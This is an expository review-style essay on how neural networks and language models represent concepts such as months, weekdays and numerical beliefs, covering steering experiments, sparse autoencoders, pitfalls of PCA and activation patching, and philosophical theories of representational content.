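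Take the four seasons, in order from winter to autumn, and suppose that each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its neighbours and 0 to its opposite. The table has the rows (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1). Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, as in the covariance matrix for four moments of smooth neural activity, so the eigenvectors are the same:

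- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2
- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 1
- (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.

PCA first subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant pattern. The last pattern has no variance, so only the middle two remain. Up to a scale factor, they put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which are the corners of a square in calendar order.

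The two surviving patterns are again a cosine and a sine. The same thing happens with twelve months if the similarity of two months depends only on the distance d between them, in either direction. Call this similarity C(d). Multiplying the table by the wave cos(2πj/12) gives, for month i,

Σ C(d) cos(2π(i + d)/12) = λ cos(2πi/12),  where λ = Σ C(d) cos(2πd/12).

The sums run over all twelve distances round the year, so the sine terms for d and −d cancel. The result is the original wave multiplied by λ, so the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave has the same λ, so the months form a circle rather than an ellipse. Waves that repeat several times a year are also eigenvectors, but they are weaker when similarity falls off smoothly with distance. The strongest of them bends the circle into a saddle shape, which can be seen by plotting a third component.

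Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 3.37 million articles from English Wikipedia. How often two months occurred together depended mainly on the interval between them, and the months' word embeddings formed the predicted circle. They found a similar circle in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They also derived the open, rippled curve formed by sequences that do not wrap around, such as historical years.

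The circle is hard to remove. The paper's abstract describes an experiment that removes all sentences in which two months occur together. In practice, the researchers replaced the table's entries for pairs of months with the value for unrelated words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The change affected only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and many other words carry information about the time of year. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. A table of just the months and ten seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but a table of the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

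### Steering along the curve

If the model uses the circle to answer questions, moving an activation along it should change the answers in an orderly way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", reduced the activations to 64 principal components, and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

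They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. For each answer, they averaged the model's probabilities for each of the seven days and for everything else combined. The model typically put most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours, so these averages also formed a loop. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability, which turns a standard measure of the difference between two distributions into an ordinary distance.

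Distances along the activation curve matched distances along the behaviour curve closely, and better than straight-line distances between activations did. The researchers then moved activations from the average for one answer to the average for another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the behaviour curve.

| Task | Correlation with behaviour distances: along curve | Straight line | Distance from normal behaviour when steering: along curve | Straight line |
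|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the probability smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday, but steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Sometimes tokens unrelated to the task gained more probability than any single day. On a perfect circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass about a fifth of the radius from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others.

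Some of this agreement comes from the researchers' decision to fit curves that visit the days in calendar order. Even if the seven average activations were all equally far apart, with no circle, a curve through them in that order would have seven equal steps. If the outputs were equally far apart too, distances along the two curves would match perfectly. The lower figure of 0.89 is arguably better evidence that the days form a ring, because straight-line distances between activations do not depend on the order chosen for the curve.

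The activation curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, so we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" there. A test in the other direction has less of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The search could have found quite different activations with the same effect, but it mostly returned to the region the model normally uses.

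### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like a smooth curve on which a point between Monday and Tuesday could mean late on Monday. Engels and colleagues had earlier found some support for such in-between meanings in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday and "very early" moved it towards Sunday, but *Spokes, not a Ring* tested the idea more thoroughly.

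They fitted the curve as Wurgaft and colleagues did but steered at layer 2, which leaves many more layers to process the change. Equal steps around the ring no longer had equal effects. The output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. A map of how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28 had seven low regions, one at each day, extending inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where small changes have little effect. By that measure, the activations between days look unlike those the model normally produces.

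Late steering is smoother because few layers remain to exaggerate or suppress differences. The steps in early steering might only reflect that each day has its own word. Gupta and colleagues mainly used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which do not require a day's name to come next. Steering still changed the model's scores for the weekday words. When they left those words out of the output measurements, the sevenfold pattern weakened but did not disappear.

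They then looked for something that might fill the gaps between days. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", changing the hour shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all (99.8%) of the variation with the hour lay outside the plane of the ring.

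An intervention showed which of these signals the model uses. Given the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the off-ring direction for time of day made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier one way and 1.1 hours later the other way. An analyst who looked only at the projection onto the ring would have seen a real, orderly effect of the hour and attributed it to the wrong direction.

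As sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became more evenly balanced between two days, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of round to the other day, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context shifting all seven days together. Subtracting that shared shift left seven distinct clusters.

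The seven days lie in calendar order, and the shortest closed route through their average activations follows the calendar. Gupta and colleagues do not conclude that the ring is spurious, but their results are evidence against assuming that every point on the fitted curve could represent something. The days of the week are an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, because there are only seven of them and each has its own word.

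### Adding months without going round the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. Even seven or twelve separate states could form a useful ring if the model instead worked out dates by moving from one state to the next, going halfway round the circle to get from August to February.

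The researchers looked for small subspaces whose contents they could copy from one question to another with predictable effects. At the last token of the question, around layer 18, they copied the contents from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model answered "February". They also copied from questions about months into plain addition problems, and the model output the expected sum in more than 60% of cases and never output a month. That figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, which the researchers think occurred because questions about dates never need a hundreds digit.

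The subspace also distinguished 9 from 21, which would share a position on a circle of twelve months because both correspond to September. The model must therefore have represented the sum and not just the month. When it answered a question incorrectly, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month. One such question was what month is twenty months after October, where the sum is 30.

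Circles still play a part in Llama's date arithmetic, but they represent ordinary numbers rather than days or months. The model's activations track a number's position on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, so 4 and 14 share a position on the circle of ten. The same 28 units in layer 18 compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues could steer answers about dates using directions fitted only to ordinary addition, although they had to amplify the signal tenfold.

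The calendar circle was present all along at the token naming the month. At the end of the question, where the model computes its answer, researchers could reliably find a circle only from layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues on slightly different models. Changing the month on the circle changes one of the numbers in the sum, but later layers need only identify the month, which they could do from twelve points in any fixed arrangement.

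By Shea's standard, the position on the circle is a good candidate for a representation of the month, but this calculation does not obviously use the order of the positions. The model might use the order elsewhere. For instance, its outputs form a loop because it gives probability to the days next to the correct one. The activation curve at layer 28, in the late stage where the circle has reappeared, matched that loop well.

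### Whether an origin in text explains the circle away

If any system that compresses word counts will form a circle of months, as the theory from Karkada and colleagues suggests, then finding the circle in a language model is very weak evidence that the model uses it. A word embedding has the circle even though it is only a table of vectors and performs no calendar task, and GPT-2 has the circle but fails at calendar arithmetic. Smooth recordings from motor cortex raised a similar problem, since PCA can produce waves from smoothness alone.

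Smoothness produces circles that need not match anything outside the recording, but the circle of months matches the calendar, and the theory explains why. Because of the weather, people write about ski resorts in some months and beaches in others, and the model's activations come to reflect this pattern during training. The match is therefore not a coincidence, which supports the claim that the circle carries information about the calendar. It is not evidence that the model uses the circle, which has to come from interventions.

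Because the ring originates in text, it is unclear whether it matches the calendar or only the pattern of word use. The two usually agree, but they differ for "May", which is also a common verb. May sits out of place in word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they fitted the circle. It seems more natural to say that the embedding correctly summarises how people use the word than that it misrepresents the month. Word use also shapes the curve for historical years, which has kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss them.

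Gemma 2 2B misplaced May on the circle of months when the word appeared alone. When "May" followed the words "The month of the year is", it moved back into its place over successive layers. The model looks as if it is representing the calendar, but the shift could also reflect patterns of word use, since "May" appears near different words in sentences about months than in other sentences. Whether the content of the representation is the calendar or those patterns depends on a theory of content for trained networks.

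Wurgaft and colleagues doubt that statistics from training can fully explain these shapes. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk through the grid, written as a list of words. Nothing in the training data would have put those words in that arrangement, yet the activations took on the shape of the grid. Steering along one side of the fitted surface changed the row the model predicted without changing the column. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the model picks up which words occur together within the prompt. If so, co-occurrence would explain the shapes in both cases, with the statistics coming from the prompt here and from the training data for days and months.

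### Curved encodings of numerical beliefs

A quantity that varies continuously is a fairer test of curves than the days of the week. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution. The researchers call this the model's belief about the mean and spread, and it is at least an estimate that can be right or wrong.

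The activations formed one curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 and another as the standard deviation went from 20 to 200. When the mean of the list switched abruptly from 300 to 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly. The spread of its predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to recover, as one might expect if the switch had increased the model's uncertainty.

Linear decoders identified the mean at every layer, with 87% accuracy at the first and 99% at the last. But a decoder trained to separate two nearby means worked poorly on means further along the curve. The direction that best separates 300 from 350 differs from the one that best separates 600 from 650, so no single task axis describes how the model encodes the mean.

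The curvature also matters for steering. Sarfati and colleagues tried to shift the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Pushing the activation in a straight line towards the average for 700 raised the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve largely preserved the spread.

The two might differ for an arithmetic reason. An even mixture of two distributions centred on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Expecting the next number to be near either 300 or 700 is different from expecting it to be near 500. The halfway point on a straight line may not produce exactly this mixture, but it doesn't produce a belief centred on 500 either.

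The intermediate points are meaningful here because a list of numbers can have a mean of 500 and the model reaches those points on its own. But the result only covers lists of numbers, and it is harder to find such a clear scale for most things people write about.

### Sparse autoencoders and the limits of directions

If some concepts lie on curves, a tool that looks for separate directions may break them up. An autoencoder could represent the days of the week with a few directions that span the plane of the ring, using several at a time, or with one direction for each day, using only one at a time. Both reconstruct the seven activations, but the penalty on using many directions at once favours the second. No single direction would then show that the days form a ring.

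In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small group of dictionary directions could rebuild each curved shape, using five types of sparse autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Rebuilding a shape generally took many more directions than the shape has dimensions. On average, the autoencoders spread each shape over many overlapping directions, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, rather than dividing it up cleanly.

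Individual autoencoder directions responded selectively to particular weekdays. Among the directions for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active once a decade, while others tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues compare these directions to neurons that each respond most strongly to a limited range of a stimulus. The combined activity of the autoencoder's units preserves the shape, but a researcher who inspects one unit at a time will miss it. This may also help explain why steering with a single autoencoder direction often works badly, since it can push the activation off the curve.

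Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping directions that point in similar ways. Bhalla and colleagues compared grouping methods on days, colours and temperature, and found that this one failed to sort the directions correctly. They got better results by grouping directions according to how they switched on and off together, including cases where one direction's activity made another's less likely. They still consider such grouping an unreliable workaround until tools exist that look for curved shapes directly.

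The criticism is weaker for weekdays if Gupta and colleagues are right that the model has seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. A dictionary with one direction per day would then describe those states quite well. It would leave out their order, but the model doesn't appear to need that order when it adds days to a date. Breaking up the curve loses more in the case of the mean of a list of numbers, where the points in between are useful.

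It is also unclear how common curved encodings are. Engels and colleagues found fewer interpretable multidimensional features than they had expected, and could not tell whether their method had missed some. Mackey and colleagues approached the question geometrically. Strengthening a concept that has its own direction from the origin moves the activation further along that direction, whereas movement around a circle centred on the origin is at right angles to the line from the centre to the activation. One can therefore roughly split an activation into straight and curved parts by checking which directions it can move in.

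The method for separating the straight and curved parts of a network's activity was validated on a small network trained to both add numbers on a 53-hour clock and copy a short list of values. The addition relied on circles and the copying on straight directions. Keeping only the straight part preserved the copying and reduced the addition to chance, and keeping only the curved part did the reverse. In three larger language models, most of the content that the readout could interpret was in the straight part, except in some artificial tasks already known to involve curves. The linear representation hypothesis may therefore be a good approximation for much of what these models encode, even though it fails for the mean of a list of numbers.

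## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows exactly what a population of neurons in a brain computes, so it is hard to tell whether a projection of its activity reflects that computation accurately. Researchers can check this in a computer chip, whose designers know what every part does, or in an artificial network they have trained to compute particular features. In these tests, dimensionality reduction tends to find real signals but can miss others that matter just as much.

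### A microprocessor running video games

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. The simulated chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike.

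For Space Invaders, they used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few components that never fall below zero. They chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared each with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip is known. One component followed the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of the chip in step, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

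These matches are correct, since the chip uses a two-phase clock. But the six components did not reveal how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that can add them, which is how an engineer would explain the chip.

The clock signal is prominent and the chip can't run without it, but it carries no information about which game is loading, because the pulse is the same for all of them. Something similar may be true of the activity that dominated Kobak and colleagues' recordings, which followed the same course whatever the stimulus or decision.

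The test was harsh in some ways. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game and did not vary anything systematically, whereas Mante and colleagues varied colour and motion. They acknowledge that much of what the chip can do therefore never appeared in their data. A supervised method might have found the numbers being added, but the analyst would have needed to know already that the chip adds.

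They also disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one game. Even those 186 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Disabling a transistor showed whether a game needed it, but not what the transistor did.

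### Two features computed equally well

Artificial networks allow a more controlled test, because an experimenter can train one network to compute two features and measure how much of its activity each one takes up. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to match the value of a single item (the easy feature), and another had to indicate whether the sum of four other items was odd (the hard feature). The networks learned to compute both perfectly, even for lists that were not used in training. Each output was computed from a weighted sum of the activity in the last layer before it, so both features had the same role in that layer.

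*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later essay on what these experiments mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed together in each. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

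Part of the difference came from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing long afterwards. Training a network on the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

The rest of the difference came from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network can determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking for "X or Y, but not both", or for "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods have different intermediate results, so the activity can spread over several directions. Lampinen and colleagues counted all of this activity by giving each of the 16 combinations of the four relevant items its own label and measuring how much variance the labels explained together. By this measure, the difference disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first, but remained large if it had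 learned both features at once.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. A feature's share of the variance therefore partly reflects training history, as well as what the network now does with the feature.

An intervention confirmed that the network used both features. Pushing the activity far enough along either feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every example, without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push because the activity for its two values was closer together.

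The bias does not always favour the easier feature. Some image-recognition networks devoted more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although they learned colour faster. Analysts therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the small components are the complicated ones. Researchers also don't know whether brains have a similar bias, since brains probably learn by different rules and have to save energy.

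### Rescaling a network without changing its output

A small calculation shows how variance and importance can come apart. Suppose an output is the sum of two hidden units, y = h₁ + h₂, and the units vary independently with a variance of 1 each. Each accounts for 50% of the variance in the hidden layer. Now multiply the first unit's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

y = (1/10)(10h₁) + h₂.

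Each input still produces the same output as before, but the first unit now accounts for 99% of the total variance (100 out of 101). PCA would return that unit as the first component, and an analyst who kept only one component would discard half of what determines the output.

Scaling every unit to the same variance before running PCA would solve this problem. But we could instead replace the first unit with nine copies, each with a ninth of the original outgoing weight. The output would again be unchanged. Nine of the ten units would now carry the first signal, so it would account for 90% of the variance even though every unit had the same variance.

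In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full range of such changes for networks with two layers of linear units. Such a network turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Let Q be any matrix that has an inverse. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged because

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁.

The hidden activity, however, can be stretched, sheared or rotated. Braun and colleagues took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged its hidden activity in the shape of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits and rearranged its activity to resemble a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any of the training images.

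If a network can do a task with almost any internal geometry, the task alone can't explain why its geometry so often matches the task's structure. Braun and colleagues asked what else could produce a match. In their linear networks, resistance to noise in the connection weights was enough, but neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs was.

The rescaled unit shows why noisy weights matter. Let its activity be a times the original and its outgoing weight 1/a. Noise in the outgoing weight causes an error that grows with the unit's activity, so the squared error is proportional to a². Noise in the incoming weights passes through the outgoing weight, so its squared error is proportional to 1/a². If the two kinds of noise matter equally when a is 1, the total is proportional to

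a² + 1/a²,

which is 2 when a is 1 and about 100 when a is 10. Noisy weights therefore penalise the lopsided version of the network. In the linear networks as a whole, they leave only one pattern of similarities among the hidden activities for different inputs, which the training data determine. The activity can still rotate or reflect, but it can't form an elephant.

Connections in brains fluctuate, so brains may be under the same pressure. The digit-recognising network also had a geometry that reflected the task before anyone rearranged it. Elephants are therefore possible but unlikely to arise on their own. Unequal variance is a more practical worry, because Lampinen and colleagues found it in networks trained in the ordinary way.

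These findings complicate comparisons between systems. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, two networks computing the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than either did to a network computing only easy features. Similar activity in two animals, such as Safaie and colleagues found in monkeys, could likewise come mainly from the features that take up the most variance, and animals with dissimilar activity could still share a computation.

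Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is an extreme case. Lampinen and colleagues point out that every step of such a calculation uses information that nobody could read with a simple decoder. This proves that a system can use information that no projection reveals. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason why brains and trained networks favour simpler formats.

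### Interventions on a chosen direction

Interventions can correct some of these errors. In the rescaled network, changing each unit separately would show that the output depends on both. But the analyst has to choose what to change, and as Lampinen and colleagues note, people usually choose a direction they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering. Someone who found only the easy feature could confirm that it affects the output and never discover the hard one.

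They mainly suggest describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking whether the known features account for all of it. Anyone who knew that the network had two outputs would notice that the direction for the easy feature never affected the second output, but it is much harder to list everything an animal does.

An intervention can also succeed by using a direction that the network itself does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's activation from one input to another. To copy only the position along a direction v, a vector of length 1, they replace activation b with

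b + (v·a − v·b)v,

where a is the activation for the other input. If the output changes as expected, it is natural to conclude that v carries the difference between the inputs.

Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs. Let a be (1, 0) and b be (−1, 0), and choose the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v·a − v·b is √2, and the patched activation is

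(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The patch along v changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Copying the whole activation instead would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. The patch used a difference that does not affect the output to activate a pathway that was inactive for both inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in a language model. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should supply the name "Juana". They trained a direction that seemed to carry the positions of the names, in a layer that earlier work had found contributed very little to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of its role, so they do not reject the method altogether.

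In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The two-coordinate example shows why the distinction is hard to make. Let w be the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2. Going from b to a increases the position along both v and w by √2. The second coordinate, which drives the output, equals (position along v − position along w)/√2. We could therefore say that the activation carries the difference between a and b twice, once along v, where it raises the output by 1, and once along w, where it lowers the output by 1. Makelov and colleagues recognise this alternative description but find it implausible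 as a general account, because a great many layers would have to contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly.

Comparing the effect of copying part of an activation with the effect of copying all of it can reveal the problem, but not which description is right. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. In the example, the effects are 1 and −1, which add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

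Learned directions often have larger effects than the whole activation. In a small language model judging film reviews, one learned direction changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review. Much of the excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, the excess mostly disappeared near the output of fourteen models.

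One recommended check is to report the effect of the whole activation next to that of the learned direction. In the Juana and Kristi example, the direction scored 46.7% and the whole layer −8%, so the comparison would have revealed the problem immediately. The check needs no extra training, but it can detect only exaggerated effects, so a direction with a modest effect might still work partly through a dormant pathway.

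### Mappings that fit any network

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For the sentence about the mango, an algorithm might first determine whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then use the order to choose the answer. To test this, researchers look for a reversible mapping from the network's activation to new coordinates, some of which should hold the order of the names. They swap those coordinates between two sentences, convert the result back into an activation, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

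The mapping is usually linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction, a perfect mapping exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof relies on a few further assumptions, the most important being that no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that can produce it.

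The rough reason is that if every input has its own activation, an unrestricted mapping can identify the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, the mapping can return an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the test succeeds whatever algorithm the network uses.

The problem also appeared in practice. With flexible mappings, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm's predictions on the name task 100% of the time in language models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to small trained models that never learned the task, though less accurately. In the largest model they tested, however, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task.

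Restricting the mapping to linear functions therefore makes the test informative, but it assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly. That assumption fails when a language model encodes the average of a list of numbers along a curve. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow. A linear mapping can also mislead, as the patch through a dormant pathway did.

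They add that their proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But their fitted mapping scored 100% on examples not used to fit it, so testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough. A useful control is to repeat the search for a mapping on an untrained network, much as researchers use surrogate data to see how much rotation to expect from ordinary features of a recording. If the search succeeds just as well there, its success in the trained network is no evidence that the trained network follows the algorithm.

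### Activations that the network never produces

In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation was (0, 1), although both inputs produced zero in the second coordinate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often create such unnatural activations. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, also produced unnatural activations.

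Some departures from natural activations are harmless, because a change that lies entirely in directions later layers ignore can't affect the output. Others can produce the expected output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. They added the average difference between the classes to two class B activations, and the network classified both as A. In one of the two cases, however, the only active unit was the third, which no natural input activates, so the result doesn't confirm that the network normally uses the average difference to recognise class A.

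A side effect may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the altered activation still led to answer A in one range of contexts, but in another range it led to a third class, C, which those contexts would not normally have produced.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues penalise interventions that move activations away from natural ones. They average natural activations that already have the intended values of the relevant variables, and train the intervention to stay close to that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty cut a measure of the difference between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and made the learned directions work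 better on classes left out of training. Steering along a fitted curve, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with the days of the week, has a similar purpose.

The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Their tests of the version that improved performance on new classes used only simple artificial settings.

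The same concern applies to brains, where it is harder to check. When Salzman, Britten and Newsome applied current to motion cells, it probably drove neighbouring cells together in a way that no moving dots would. But a hidden pathway could explain the shift in the monkeys' reports only if it happened to favour the same direction as the cells.

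## What fixes the content of a trained network's activations

An intervention can show that a direction in a trained network's state space affects the output, but not what position along that direction represents. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what determines this. The question has become more practical now that AI developers use tools that turn a model's activations into English sentences, because someone has to judge whether those sentences are accurate.

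### Positions in a hidden layer as meanings

In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described NETtalk, a small network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds. It had a hidden layer of 80 units between its inputs and outputs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the layer's activity for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then grouped similar averages. Vowels fell into one large group and consonants into another. The target outputs described how the mouth forms each sound, which partly separates vowels from consonants, but they did not name those categories.

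Researchers soon applied PCA to hidden layers too. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study as an early example. Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of a sentence and plotted the path of its activity as the words arrived. One component separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones, a difference that matters for predicting the verb.

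The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning, called state-space semantics, on results like these. In this theory, a concept is a region of state space, and two concepts are similar in meaning if their regions are close together. He also applied the idea to brains, suggesting that the colours we see might be positions in a space with three axes, running from red to green, yellow to blue and dark to light.

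Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that the theory assumes what it should explain. They argued that labelling an axis "red to green" already gives it content. Without the label, the axis is only the activity of a group of units. Two brains with different neurons then have different axes, so it makes no sense to ask whether their concepts lie in the same place.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the second part of the objection in 2000 by comparing distances between activations instead of their positions. Suppose a network with two hidden units places three colours at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), and a network with three hidden units places them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 5). The networks' axes don't correspond, but the distances between the colours are 3, 4 and 5 in both. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with different numbers of hidden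 units and different input formats to classify colours, and found that the distances correlated strongly between networks.

This shows that two networks can arrange the same things in the same way, but it doesn't answer the first part of the objection. Laakso and Cottrell knew which activations to compare because they knew which colour had produced each one. Without that information, the same three distances would match three towns 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart just as well, so the content has to come partly from something outside the space.

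Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, used shared structure to identify the vehicles of content. He proposed that the vehicles in some networks are clusters of points in a hidden layer's state space. Networks that learn the same task can then share vehicles even if they have different weights and numbers of units.

He argues that the clusters have content because their content helps explain how networks classify new cases correctly. Suppose a network has learned to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks, and it correctly classifies a new echo as a mine. The new activation fell in a certain region, and the later weights send everything in that region to the same output. This explains why the network answered "mine", but not why the answer was correct. To explain that, we need to mention that training had gathered the echoes of mines into that cluster.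 The proposal suits networks that sort things into categories. It is harder to apply when a language model encodes the average of a list of numbers along a continuous curve, which has no clusters.

### Testing for information, use and error

More recent accounts start from experiments that researchers can run on a network. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular:

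1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The model uses that information to perform its task.
3. An activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Philosophers widely accept conditions like these. Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition, and her main contribution is a way to test each one.

To test whether activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The better the probe predicts the property for new inputs, the more information about it the activations must carry. This is essentially the evidence about sensitivity that Pohl and colleagues describe for brains.

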